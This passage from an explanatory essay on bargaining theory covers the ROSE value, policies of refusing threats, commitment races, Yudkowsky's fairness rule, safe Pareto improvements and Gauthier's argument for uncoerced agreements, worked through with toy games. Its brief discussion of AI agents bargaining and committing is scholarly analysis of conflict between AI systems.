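3. The follower can propose another plan, which covers both players' actions and a payment. If the leader accepts, the plan binds both of them.
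4. If the leader refuses, the original commitment stands, and the follower gives whichever reply is best for themselves.

In the ditch game, a coin toss decides who leads. Alice gets 4 if she leads and 3 if Bob does, so her expected payoff before the toss is 3.5. Bob's is 4.5, and both expected payoffs equal the players' ROSE values.

Rong and Halpern's concept gives the same outcome without a coin toss if we replace their deals with promises to pay for particular replies, so that players can add rewards to the original game but not punishments. Each player's benchmark is then the surplus they could extract by leading under ROSE. In the ditch game, the benchmarks are 4 for Alice and 5 for Bob, but the total to share is 8. Each gets 0.5 less than their benchmark, so Alice again gets 3.5 and Bob 4.5. The two methods agree in every two-player game because both divide the greatest total so that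 the players end up equally far from what each could have extracted.

ROSE therefore has a strategic foundation for two players, in the limited sense that a fairly simple game produces it. The models that reward threats also have a strategic foundation in this sense, so the rules of the ROSE game need independent justification.

One rule lets the leader make a payment, but not an act of harm, depend on the follower's reply. Suppose Bob could also sign a contract to plough if Alice pays him 30 and wreck the crop if she doesn't. If we count signing this contract as one of his actions and paying 30 as one of hers, his extractable surplus rises from 4 to 30, while hers stays at 6. The ROSE value then gives him 17, as Rong and Halpern's formula did. The two solutions differ in the tractor game only because Rong and Halpern's allows punishments that depend on the reply.

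An institution could supply this rule. A court might enforce Alice's promise to pay for ploughing but refuse to enforce Bob's contract to destroy her crop. Bob's threats would then fail because of the law, so their failure wouldn't show what two rational people would do without it. In the war of attrition, Bob didn't even need a contract, since a small chance that he was stubborn was enough to make his threat work.

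Using a coin toss to decide who leads also needs a justification. In the tractor game, who leads makes no difference, and in the ditch game leading is worth only 1. But in Chicken, the leader commits to going straight and gets 4, while the follower gets nothing. Both drivers would therefore try to commit before anyone could toss a coin. Rubinstein's model largely avoids this problem because the other person can always make a counteroffer, and when the rounds are short it hardly matters who goes first. In the ROSE game, the leader's commitment removes that chance to reply on equal terms. Giving each player an equal chance to lead is a natural choice if they are in identical positions or if nobody knows who will be quicker, but it is an assumption about the situation or about fairness.

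The follower's inability to commit is the hardest rule to justify. When Alice leads in the tractor game, she offers Bob 4 because she knows he will accept. If he had already bound himself to plough for no less than 9, she would have to offer 9. Likewise, if Alice had already bound herself never to pay more than 4, Bob would gain nothing by leading with a contract to wreck her crop. A rational person in either role has reason to want such a commitment before the game begins, so a derivation of ROSE from strategic play would have to explain why only the leader can make one.

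## Attempts to derive the outcome from policies of refusing threats

If people can bind themselves before bargaining starts, the obvious policy for Alice is never to let Bob's ability to wreck her crop raise what she pays for ploughing. Updateless and functional decision theory both recommend this policy against a blackmailer who can predict her response. It is easy to defend when only Alice can adopt a policy, but much harder to apply when Bob can too.

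### The argument for refusing

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an early version of the argument in 1984. He imagined two people on a desert island who can't hide their dispositions from each other. One always carries out threats and has a bomb that would kill them both, so the other has to work as a slave. If the slave became someone who ignores all threats, the slavery would almost certainly end, because a threat would then lead only to an explosion that neither of them wants.

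Applied to Alice and Bob, the argument has four premises:

1. Bob threatens Alice only if he expects to gain by it.
2. He can tell beforehand whether she would give in.
3. He decides whether to threaten her in the light of her policy, and would decide differently if her policy were different.
4. She can keep to her policy when a threat arrives, even if giving in would then cost her less.

If all four hold, a policy of paying invites threats, while a policy of refusing prevents them and so costs nothing.

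Refusing can be the better policy for Alice even if Bob's predictions are imperfect. Suppose that he demands 15 when he thinks she would pay, and wrecks the crop if she then refuses. When he thinks she would refuse, he ploughs for 4. If he misjudges her with probability *e*, a policy of refusing gives her 6 − 26*e* on average and a policy of paying gives her −5 + 11*e*. Refusing is better if he misjudges her less than about 30% of the time.

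But he does have to know something about Alice in particular. If he knows only what share of farmers refuse, he will treat her the same way whatever her policy is. Demanding 15 gets him 15 from each farmer who pays and nothing from each who refuses, while ploughing always earns him 4. He therefore threatens everyone unless more than 11 in 15 farmers refuse. If fewer do, Alice gets −20 by refusing and −5 by paying. Under functional decision theory, she might still have reason to refuse if enough other farmers reason exactly as she does, since they would then all refuse together, but she has no such reason if most of them reason differently.

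Parfit's story also bears on whether Alice should keep to her policy once a threat has arrived. The bomb's owner, forgetting that the former slave now ignores threats, demands a coconut and blows up the island when the former slave refuses. Parfit thought it had been rational to become someone who ignores threats but irrational to ignore this one. Updateless and functional decision theorists disagree. The dispute matters less for bargaining than for philosophy, because Bob cares about what Alice will do, not whether it is rational.

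The most doubtful premise is that Bob's choice depends on Alice's policy. *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) shows how easy it is to assume this by mistake. Suppose a driver in Chicken believes that there is one rational way to play and that the other driver knows what it is. She can reasonably think, "If I'm going to go straight, he expects me to", because if she learned that she will go straight, she would conclude that going straight is rational. It doesn't follow that if she *were* to go straight, he would expect it and swerve. If swerving is the rational choice, he expects her to swerve, and going straight would surprise him.

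Gibbard compares this to an arithmetic test. Someone has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect the money only by giving the correct total. Someone good at arithmetic can be confident that if they are going to answer $130, the total is $130. But choosing $130 because it is more than $125 won't make it the correct total, and they would win nothing.

Functional decision theory can avoid this mistake. If Bob predicts Alice's decision by working through how she decides, he would have predicted differently had she decided differently. If he only considers what rational people do, or made his plans without considering her, she can't count on him to respond to her decision. The argument therefore depends on how Bob chooses, which Alice can't settle by being rational.

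### When both drivers refuse to give way

Bob can use the same argument as Alice. Diffractor imagines a driver in Chicken who announces that he will go straight, since the other driver's best response is then to swerve. If she says she will crash into him unless he agrees to share the gains, he dismisses this as a threat, because she says it only to make him give in. Two drivers who both reason like this will crash, because each regards their own plan as fixed and the other's as extortion.

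*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) describes the difficulty more generally. Two updateless players each avoid letting their demand depend on the other's, because this dependence would weaken their position. Each then chooses without knowing the other's choice, as in ordinary simultaneous Chicken, and what they do depends on their initial beliefs. With the payoffs we have used, a driver expects to do better by going straight if they think the probability that the other will swerve is above 10/13, or about 77%. If both drivers put it at 80%, both go straight and get −10.

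A policy of refusing threats therefore needs a symmetric form that both drivers can follow without disaster. If they act independently, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to swerve with probability 10/13. They then crash about 5% of the time and average 0.77 each. A shared coin toss to decide who swerves would raise that average to 2. But a driver who accepts the toss has stopped insisting on going straight, and the argument for refusing threats gives no reason to do that. The argument helps even less in the tractor and ditch cases, where the two sides aren't in identical positions and a coin toss isn't obviously fair.

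### Policies for responding to policies

Letting one player commit first would avoid the crash, but the other player can then become the leader by choosing a policy for how to respond. Diffractor therefore had to limit what initiative games allow. The tractor game shows how the leader changes if we treat payments as actions.

| Level | Who commits | The commitment | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | To pay 4 if Bob ploughs | 4 |
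| 2 | Bob | To plough if Alice pays 30, and otherwise wreck the crop | 30 |
| 3 | Alice | To pay 4 if Bob's policy is to plough for 4, and nothing if he has any other policy | 4 |
| 4 | Bob | To plough if Alice's rule for responding to policies gives him 30, and otherwise wreck the crop | 30 |

(The exact prices would be slightly above 4 and slightly below 30, so that the other person strictly prefers to agree.)

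At each level, the other person does what is best for them given the commitment. Alice can hurt Bob only by refusing to pay him, so the best she can do is bring the price back to 4. If she had a weapon of her own, she could use her turns to threaten him too.

Conditional commitments have no highest level at which the price could be settled. Modelling them all together doesn't determine the price either, because every price from 4 to 30 can be an equilibrium under the folk theorem for commitment devices.

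### Whether ROSE has a reason to stop at the first level

ROSE uses only the first level, because Diffractor thought that extortion starts at the second. At that level, Alice would rather be a rock, which can't respond to anyone's policy, than a person Bob can influence.

This test doesn't clearly favour the first level, because the follower in an initiative game can also wish they had fewer options. With the shared lawn, for example, the follower gets 5 instead of 1 if their sprinkler breaks. Only the leader is sure never to regret having an extra option, and the same is true of whoever leads at any other level.

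Diffractor also suggests that Alice might want to resolve early on to assume that Bob will respond selfishly to her action. She would ignore any sign that he won't, unless he offers her something better than she would get from his selfish response. If she does this before Bob chooses his policy, his contract to wreck the crop is useless, because carrying it out would get him 0 when he could have had 4.

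But Bob could resolve just as early to assume that Alice will pay anything less than the value of what he can destroy, and to ignore any sign that she won't. Either resolution works against an opponent who hasn't yet made one. Stopping at the first level is therefore a stipulation that an arbitrator could reasonably impose but that a rational opponent need not accept.

### Commitment races

If the advantage goes to whoever commits before the other responds, everyone has a reason to commit early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents who judge every action by its expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will make a threat whenever they expect it to work, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Each can therefore gain a great deal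 by making a commitment that the other has to take as given.

The order in which people learn about each other matters in such a race, and it can differ from chronological order. If Bob works out what Alice has resolved before he settles his own policy, he will adapt to it. So he does better to settle his policy before he thinks about hers, and she has the same incentive. Both are then likely to commit to policies before thinking them through.

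Policies of refusing threats can lead two agents into a ruinous fight even if neither wants to exploit the other. Kokotajlo imagines two agents who resolve to punish bullies severely. One thinks it is bullying to ask for more than the Nash solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the standard, so they go to war when they meet.

The evening out shows how small the original disagreement can be. If Alice will be stranded without an agreement, the Nash solution gives her 0 and Bob 1, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives her 0.4 and Bob 0.9. Suppose Bob has bound himself to accept nothing worse for him than the Nash solution, and Alice has bound herself to accept nothing worse for her than Kalai–Smorodinsky. They don't agree, so Alice gets −5 and Bob, who held out for an extra 0.1, gets 0.

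Kokotajlo argues that we can't count on people being sensible enough to make better commitments than these, because the pressure to commit early is also a pressure to commit before becoming sensible. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and she was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it.

Alice is still in the race if she becomes updateless, because doing so amounts to making many commitments at once. DiGiovanni grants that it can protect her from some careless commitments. For example, if she refused Bob's terms only because she had never heard of the fairness rule he was using, a sufficiently open-minded version of the policy would let her reconsider. But she and Bob would each still have a reason to keep their demands independent of the other's.

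There are ways to slow the race. A commitment works only if the other side learns of it, and a commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a driver can wear a blindfold so as not to see that a rival has thrown away the steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw the wheel away. Kokotajlo suggested committing temporarily to studying bargaining in general, without thinking about what particular opponents might do, until one has found a policy with good properties. Both ideas give Alice more time, but she still needs a policy to adopt afterward.

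### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Functional Decision Theory*, thinks a good policy would make the race pointless. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he proposed the basic idea that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also ends up with less than its fair share.

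In his example, you and another player will play four rounds of a game in which each of you can cooperate or defect. You get 12 each if you both always cooperate and 8 each if neither of you ever does. The other player offers a deal worth 9 to you and 14 to them. The deal is better for you than 8, but accepting it would give everyone who can predict you a reason to offer the same deal. If the other player sincerely thinks that 11 for you and 13 for them is fair, though, you could agree on 10 for you and 11 for them. You would both get more than 8, and they would get less than the 12 they would have had under your idea of fairness.

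Yudkowsky later gave a probabilistic version. Suppose Alice and Bob must divide 100 and get nothing if they disagree. Alice thinks 50 each is fair, but Bob demands 60. If she accepts with a probability just below 5/6, his expected payoff is slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so he gains nothing by asking for more than half. The table shows the upper limits on her probability of accepting larger demands.

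| Bob's demand | Alice accepts with a probability just below | Bob's average payoff, just below | Alice's average payoff, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Always accepts | Exactly 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33 |
| 70 | 71% | 50 | 21 |
| 80 | 63% | 50 | 13 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 6 |

Alice should go a little further below the limit as Bob's demand grows, so that demanding more always leaves him worse off. She still gets more than she would by refusing every unfair offer. If Bob sincerely has a different idea of fairness, they still reach a deal most of the time.

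The rule also removes the advantage of committing first, because Alice accepts a demand of 60 with the same probability even if Bob has irrevocably bound himself to it. In Chicken, if a fair outcome gives each driver 2 and Bob has thrown away his steering wheel, Alice can swerve with a probability just below 6/7. Bob then gets just under 2 on average. Alice gets about −1.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 she would get by always swerving but much better than the −10 from a certain crash.

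The rule deters Bob only if he is responding to it. DiGiovanni objects that Alice has no good reason to be confident that he is. She chose a policy that doesn't depend on his, to avoid exploitation, and he may have done the same. He may have decided to demand 60 from everyone because he thinks most people will give in to an unconditional demand.

Whether Bob gains by demanding 60 depends on whom he expects to meet. If one person in ten always accepts 60, the other nine have to lower their acceptance rate from 83% to about 81% to stop him from gaining. If half the population always accepts, the rest have to lower theirs to 67%. If more than five in six always accept, the others can't deter him even by refusing every time. Yudkowsky similarly argued that in the 2013 version, which doesn't use chance, the unfair deals an agent accepts have to get worse for the other side quickly enough that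 unfair demands aren't worthwhile even if a few people give in. The number who give in depends on the population, and Alice and Bob may estimate it differently.

### How two biased versions of the rule lead to ROSE

Diffractor connects Yudkowsky's rule to the ROSE value by supposing that Alice and Bob both apply the rule with a bias in their own favour. In the ditch game, they each get 4 if Alice commits first, while Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 5 if Bob commits first. Each treats the order in which they commit first as the standard of fairness.

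Alice therefore thinks Bob is entitled to 4 and prevents him from getting more. Bob thinks Alice is entitled to 3 and prevents her from getting more. This leaves Alice with 3 and Bob with 4, a total of 7. Since they could produce 8 by maintaining the ditch and paying each other, they agree to do that and split the extra 1 equally. Alice ends up with 3.5 and Bob with 4.5, their ROSE values.

The same steps give the ROSE value in every two-player game with payments. In the tractor game, both orders give Alice 6 and Bob 4, so the two standards match and nothing is left to split. In Chicken, each driver would hold the other to 0, and they would then divide the 4 equally.

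The fallback is less damaging than the one behind the coco value, because each person reduces the other's payoff only as far as their own idea of fairness requires. But neither of them would selfishly choose it after talks had failed. Diffractor rejected the coco value's fallback because people name it only to influence the negotiations, and this fallback also depends on people being willing to give up something to enforce a policy.

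A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post had already suggested that each side should receive what the other considers fair. Alice's idea of fairness would then affect only Bob's payoff, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating. The commenter also noticed that the result would leave room for improvement, and that people could use blackmail when negotiating over that improvement.

Splitting the improvement equally brings back the incentive to exaggerate. If Alice claims Bob is entitled to only 3.5 in the ditch game, the fallback becomes 3 for her and 3.5 for him. That leaves 1.5 to split, so she ends up with 3.75 instead of 3.5. ROSE avoids this by calculating each person's entitlement from the initiative games, not from their claims. ROSE therefore lacks the rule's protection against self-serving ideas of fairness, and justifying it requires an independent reason to trust the initiative games.

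### Where the idea of fairness comes from

Alice can't use Yudkowsky's rule until she knows what is fair. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2013. He assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and hoped that learning how to apply such a definition would help people find it. *Nonexploited Bargaining*, a 2017 post in the series *Cooperative Oracles*, formalizes the idea and also takes as given which outcomes each player regards as fair.

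When Bob demands 15 and will wreck the crop if Alice refuses, how often she should pay depends heavily on the price she thinks is fair. If she thinks 4 is fair, she should pay 15 with a probability just below 4/15, or 27%. If she thinks 7 is fair, the limit is 7/15, or 47%. If she accepts the coco value, 15 is fair and she should always pay. She can use the rule to defend any of these prices, but it gives her no reason to prefer one.

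Bob can even use this rule to enforce his threat. Suppose he sincerely believes that the coco value, which gives Alice −5, is fair, and she offers him 4. If he ploughs for 4 with a probability just below 15/26 and wrecks the crop otherwise, her average payoff is just under −5, so she doesn't profit from an offer he considers unfair. To derive threat resistance from this rule, one would first have to show that Bob's standard of fairness is wrong.

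Diffractor's construction fills the gap with initiative games, but these assume that the follower accepts offers that Yudkowsky's rule would usually have them refuse. If Alice leads when they divide 100, Bob accepts a tiny share because it is better than nothing. If Bob leads, Alice does the same. Each therefore holds the other to 0 when leading, and ROSE then gives the attractive result of 50 each.

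Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to avoid competing over who can reason at the higher level by using policies that give opponents no reason to try. In an exchange about commitment races, another commenter objected that Bob could reward or punish Alice according to how closely her standard of fairness matched his own, giving her a reason to adopt his standard just as her rule gives him a reason to adopt hers. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky's preference for policies that don't reward such manoeuvres is itself an idea of fairness, applied to policies instead of divisions, and that agents need not share it.

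Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, was also doubtful. He had been thinking about the problem since 2009 and didn't know how to generalise Yudkowsky's treatment of a single game into a decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic difficulty he couldn't resolve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution should have, and didn't claim to have derived one from first principles.

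### Making failed threats less harmful

Some researchers have tried to reduce the damage from failed bargaining without deciding what is fair. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to the way people bargain that leave everyone at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. The usual method is to make conflict less harmful while everyone still bargains as if it were as harmful as before.

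One example is a *surrogate goal*, something a person starts to care about so that others will threaten it instead of what the person originally valued. Suppose Alice would pay 15 nine times out of ten, and Bob wrecks her crop when she refuses. On average, she gets −6.5 and he gets 13.5. She then puts up a worthless scarecrow and resolves to respond to threats against it exactly as she would to threats against her crop. If carrying out a threat against the scarecrow would leave Bob with 0.1, rather than the 0 he gets when he wrecks the crop, he will prefer to threaten the scarecrow.

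Alice still pays nine times out of ten, but when she refuses, her crop survives and she gets 0 instead of −20. Her average payoff rises to −4.5 and Bob's to 13.51. However, the price is still 15, and Alice's payoff is still below the 6 she would get under ROSE.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, regards this as an advantage. In its April 2026 research agenda, it argues that such improvements don't require the parties to agree on a fair division, which even advanced AIs might fail to do. Since everyone makes the same demands as before, the improvements also don't make either side easier to exploit or conflict more likely.

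One of its examples is a commitment race in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before they can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other's proved incompatible, but an AI that made this promise would invite higher demands. The Center proposes that the AIs keep their original demands and change only what happens if those demands conflict. For instance, they could agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

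Each side still needs a reason to take part. If Alice now loses only a scarecrow by refusing Bob, she may be tempted to refuse more often, and Bob would then go back to threatening the crop. The Center therefore studies conditions on how people set their demands. *Participation independence* requires Alice to make the same demands as if Bob hadn't taken part. *Foreknowledge independence* requires her to make the same demands as if she had known in advance that he wouldn't. If Alice demands 60% whether or not Bob takes part, but would have demanded 50% if she had known in advance that he wouldn't, she meets the first condition but not the second. The Center hasn't established which condition is necessary.

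The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which is another bargaining problem. According to the agenda, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions in 2024 under which everyone would choose to adopt the same one, and nobody would end up worse off than if they had fully accepted the other side's demand. The proof assumes that the parties commit simultaneously, can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect those who decline the improvement to bargain harder against those who adopt it. The Center is now trying to weaken these assumptions and plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later.

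When Alice demands 50 out of 100 and Bob demands 60, this guarantee gives her at least 40 and him at least 50. Each would also get this amount if held to the share the other considered fair. Both amounts are much better than nothing, but the guarantee doesn't determine who should get the remaining 10. If Bob had demanded 90 instead, Alice would have been guaranteed only 10.

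## The argument that rational agents keep only uncoerced agreements

Alice needs a standard of fairness to refuse unfair demands, but Bob can likewise refuse demands using a standard that rewards threats. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rationality itself favours a standard free of coercion. He argued that people who agree only under coercion have little reason to keep their word once the coercion ends, so bargainers who want an agreement to last should start from a position that nobody reached by coercion.

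### Starting from what people can do to each other

Earlier writers had applied bargaining theory to justice without this restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) credits Richard Braithwaite as the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he imagined that Luke, who plays classical piano, lives next door to Matthew, who plays jazz trumpet. They can hear each other through the wall and are free to play at the same hour each evening.

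| Who plays | Luke's payoff | Matthew's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 2 |
| Only Luke | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew | 4 | 10 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 |

Braithwaite's method gives Matthew 26 evenings out of every 43 and Luke 17. Matthew gets more because he would rather both of them play than neither, while Luke would rather neither play, so a breakdown in talks is worse for Luke. Nash's theory of threats gives Matthew even more, 13 evenings out of 14. ROSE gives each of them half the evenings, because either could commit to playing every night, and the other would then prefer to keep quiet.

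In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that giving people shares in proportion to their threat advantage is not a conception of justice. He noted that if Matthew played the drums and didn't care whether Luke played, Braithwaite's method would let Matthew play as often as he liked. Rawls thought the analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

The economist James Buchanan wanted to do without such a moral starting point. Buchanan (1975), in *Constitutional Contract*, considers two people on an island without law. Each divides their effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing from the other, until neither can gain by changing only their own division. Buchanan calls the result the natural equilibrium. Both can then gain by agreeing to guard and steal less, and this agreement is the beginning of law. But if one of them is much stronger, they may agree on something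 close to slavery, in which the weaker person works for the stronger for a little more than subsistence. Buchanan wanted to explain how rights could emerge among unequal people, and he denied that there was anything special about a starting point where each person keeps what they produce.

Gauthier rejected both Buchanan's starting point and Harsanyi's. Buchanan's resembles the equilibrium fallback, since it includes only harm that benefits the person who does it. Bob therefore gets 7 for ploughing, but about 17 if a rival farmer offers him 4.01 to drive over Alice's crop. Harsanyi's also includes threats that nobody would want to carry out, which is how Bob gets 15.

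### Why it can pay to keep an agreement

To show that coerced agreements are unstable, Gauthier first had to explain why rational people would keep any agreement that nobody enforces. He compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* breaks an agreement whenever doing so benefits them. A *constrained maximiser* keeps it even then, as long as the other side is likely to do the same.

If people could hide whether they were disposed to keep agreements, they would do better by breaking them. Gauthier assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, though not perfectly.

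The drainage ditch example shows how much the argument depends on this assumption. Suppose half the people Alice might share a ditch with are constrained and half are straightforward maximisers. When two constrained people meet, they recognise each other 80% of the time, and both maintain the ditch. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained person into maintaining it alone 20% of the time. In all other cases, both neglect the ditch. Alice then averages 2.1 if she is constrained and 1.4 if she isn't. If constrained people recognise each other only 60% of the time and are fooled 40% of the time, she averages 1.7 if she is constrained and 1.8 if she isn't, so the argument fails.

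### Which agreements to keep

Being trustworthy doesn't require keeping every agreement. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, sets out the distinction that Gauthier's next step depends on. A *broadly compliant* person will keep any agreement that is better for them than no cooperation, while a *narrowly compliant* person will keep only those that give them at least a fair share. If everyone were broadly compliant, some people would find it worthwhile to demand far more than their share, but nobody could gain by demanding more if everyone were narrowly compliant. Gauthier concluded that narrow compliance is the rational disposition.

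His story of masters and slaves connects this disposition to the starting point of bargaining. In a version with numbers added, a slave grows 10 units of food. The master takes 8 but spends 3 on guards, and the beatings cost the slave as much as the remaining 2 are worth. The master therefore ends up with 5 and the slave with 0. If the slave worked willingly, the two would have all 10 to share. Splitting the gain of 5 equally would give the master 7.5 and the slave 2.5. They agree to this split, and the master dismisses the guards.

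The former slave now hands over 7.5 units a year only in exchange for the removal of guards who have already gone, and could keep all 10 units by stopping. In Gauthier's story, the former slaves do stop, and the masters discover that the deal depended entirely on the power to coerce, which they gave up as part of it.

Gauthier therefore argued that rational bargaining must begin from a position in which nobody has made themselves better off by making someone else worse off. He called this condition the *proviso*, after Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke's rule that people who take land for themselves must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Someone is worse off in Gauthier's sense if they have less than they would have had in the other person's absence. The proviso allows people to harm others when this is the only way to avoid becoming worse off themselves.

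In the tractor game, Alice gets 0 if Bob keeps the tractor, the same as she would get if he weren't there. Driving over her crop would leave her with less than 0, so bargaining has to start from 0 for Alice and 4 for Bob. The rival's 4.01 doesn't change this starting point, because Bob would earn it by making Alice worse off. The proviso therefore removes the sudden jump in price that occurred with the equilibrium fallback.

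To divide the gain, Gauthier used a rule called *minimax relative concession*. Each person first claims the most they could get without pushing anyone else below the starting point. Their relative concession is the fraction of their possible gain that they give up:

(claim − payoff) / (claim − starting payoff)

The rule selects the agreement that makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible. With two people, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Alice can claim 6 and Bob 10. If each concedes half of the possible gain, Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 7. So even if every step of Gauthier's argument is correct, it leads to a different threat-free price from the ROSE value's 4.

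### When refusing costs too much

The slave in the story was better off with the coerced deal than without it. If the master would accept nothing fairer, a slave who could be trusted to keep the bargain would get 2.5, while one known to be narrowly compliant would stay enslaved and get 0. Gauthier accepted that a weak person might rationally *acquiesce* in such terms, but he distinguished acquiescence from the willing compliance that fair terms deserve. He also accepted that people with better technology could often extract acquiescence, because he assumed in his argument for the proviso that the parties were technological equals.

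This concession matters a great deal for threats because the power behind a coerced agreement can last a long time. Bob, for example, will still own a tractor next spring. The story shows only that coerced agreements may not outlast that power.

The usual reply is that refusing coerced deals discourages coercion. But Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman pointed out that one person's refusal may discourage very little. If most people give in, exploiters will go on making unfair demands, and the few who refuse will miss out on deals. If most people refuse, exploiters will be rare anyway, and anyone who gives in can benefit from others' refusals while still making deals with the few exploiters who remain.

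Koons expressed this objection as a series of games. In a three-person game, everyone who deals fairly with two others gets 5, so all three being narrowly compliant is an equilibrium. But broad compliance is never worse than narrow compliance and is sometimes better. Against two exploiters, for example, a broadly compliant person gets 1 and a narrowly compliant person gets 0. Anyone with the slightest suspicion that someone else might become an exploiter therefore has a reason to give up narrow compliance.

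Koons's solution is for people who refuse unfair deals to also refuse to deal with anyone who accepts them. The table shows how this changes the choice facing two potential victims in a game that also includes two potential exploiters. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

| Your policy | The other victim's policy | Your payoff if refusers deal with anyone who is fair to them | Your payoff if refusers also shun those who give in |
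|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 2 | 3 |
| Refuse | Give in | 0 | 0 |
| Give in | Refuse | 3 | 1 |
| Give in | Give in | 1 | 2 |

In the first case, each victim does better by giving in, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both refused. In the second case, each does best by matching the other's choice.

Shunning only the people who accept unfair deals isn't enough. Someone could refuse such deals but keep dealing with people who accept them, and so benefit from others' shunning without giving up any partners. Agents would have to shun these free riders too, along with anyone who deals with them. Koons therefore proposed *recursively narrow compliance*, the disposition to cooperate only on fair terms and only with others who have this disposition. The definition refers to itself, but he showed how to build it up one level at a time.

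If everyone has this disposition, nobody gains by abandoning it. But a population of victims who all give in is also stable. Koons argued that the victims would coordinate on refusing, because both prefer that outcome. This is plausible if they can talk beforehand, but someone who starts refusing alone gets 0 instead of 2.

### Choosing a standard without assuming morality

Recursively narrow compliance also does not determine which terms are fair. Koons points out that it has infinitely many versions, one for each conception of fairness, and that any of them would be stable if everyone adopted it. A population could therefore refuse every agreement that gave people less than the coco value does. Bob would do well in such a population, and Alice could gain nothing by holding out for more.

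Coercion is wasteful, which might be a reason to prefer Gauthier's version. In another of Koons's games, two people each get 3 if neither preys on the other. If bargaining starts from the outcome of predation, a lone predator gets 4 and the victim gets 1, so both prey on each other and get 2 each. If it starts from Gauthier's proviso, predation gains them nothing, so they stay at 3. Both would therefore prefer the proviso.

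Koons thinks this argument has a crucial flaw. The parties could start from an imaginary conflict in which each has their natural strength but none of the weapons or defences they have acquired. Nobody could then improve their terms by buying a weapon, so there would be no wasteful arms race, but the strong would still get more for being strong. The waste argument is a good reason to ignore weapons that people might acquire in order to bargain better, but not to ignore a power to harm that they already have.

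In a group of more than two, some people can also gain bargaining power by forming a bloc. In Koons's example, three people bargaining separately would agree on 2 each. If the first two form a bloc beforehand, they can count on 1 each without the third, and the same rule gives them 3 each and the third 1.5. The bloc threatens only to withhold its cooperation, which the proviso allows, yet Koons describes the result as a tyranny of the majority.

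Other critics thought that Gauthier assumed some of the morality he meant to derive. Lehning observes in *Right Constraints?* that rights are the basis of Gauthier's agreement, not something the parties agree on. He quotes Gauthier's claim that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". That claim may well be true, but a bargainer who cares only about their own payoff has no reason to want an impartial outcome.

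Gauthier answered that rational people will comply only if the proviso is met, so they need no prior concern for morality. But Alice's resolve to keep only uncoerced agreements helps her in the same way that Bob's resolve to accept nothing below the coco value helps him. Buchanan's stronger islander, who does better by fighting than by living on their own produce, would not choose the proviso either. To show that rational agents would choose the proviso, we need a difference between Alice's resolve and Bob's that matters to both of them.

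### Why a promise may differ from a threat

One possible difference is that rational people can bind themselves to keep promises but not to carry out threats, though it isn't obvious why. If people can become constrained maximisers, who keep promises even when doing so leaves them worse off, they could presumably also become people who carry out threats that leave them worse off. Gauthier himself had defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it was rational to retaliate.

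In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gave up that defence. He began with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first wants help with the harvest and could promise to help in return, but is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by keeping the promise. The second will help only if the promise is sincere, and can tell whether it is. The first farmer therefore does best by being someone who would return the help.

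Gauthier proposed that it is rational to keep a commitment if keeping it leaves you better off than making no commitment would have. The first farmer passes this test, because exchanging help is better than harvesting alone. So does someone who offers $100 for an object worth that much to them and then learns that the owner would have taken $50. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that they need the time to prepare for an important interview, would have done better to promise nothing, so they can rationally break the promise.

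Threats normally fail the test. In Gauthier's example, two farms share a lane, and the nearer farmer threatens to let the shared stretch decay if the farmer at the far end stops helping to maintain it. The far farmer stops anyway. The nearer farmer would rather maintain the lane alone than have no usable lane, so carrying out the threat would leave them worse off than if they had never made it. A rational person who foresees this can't sincerely make the threat, and a neighbour who can judge sincerity will ignore it.

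A promise requires a sacrifice after it has worked and you have received the benefit, whereas a threat requires one only after it has failed. If Bob threatens to wreck the crop and Alice refuses his demand, wrecking it gives him 0, when he could have had at least 4 by never threatening her. By Gauthier's test he shouldn't wreck the crop, so he can't sincerely threaten to.

A defence of threat resistance needs this asymmetry, which doesn't rely on calling threats immoral. But Gauthier found that his test was too strict about promises. Suppose a farmer expects an exchange of help to be worth 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange is a good risk because it is worth 6.4 on average. But if the farmer is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave them with 0 instead of 5, so under the test they should break it. The neighbour can foresee this, and would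 get 8 from a promise that holds only in good conditions but 9 from not helping, so the two make no deal.

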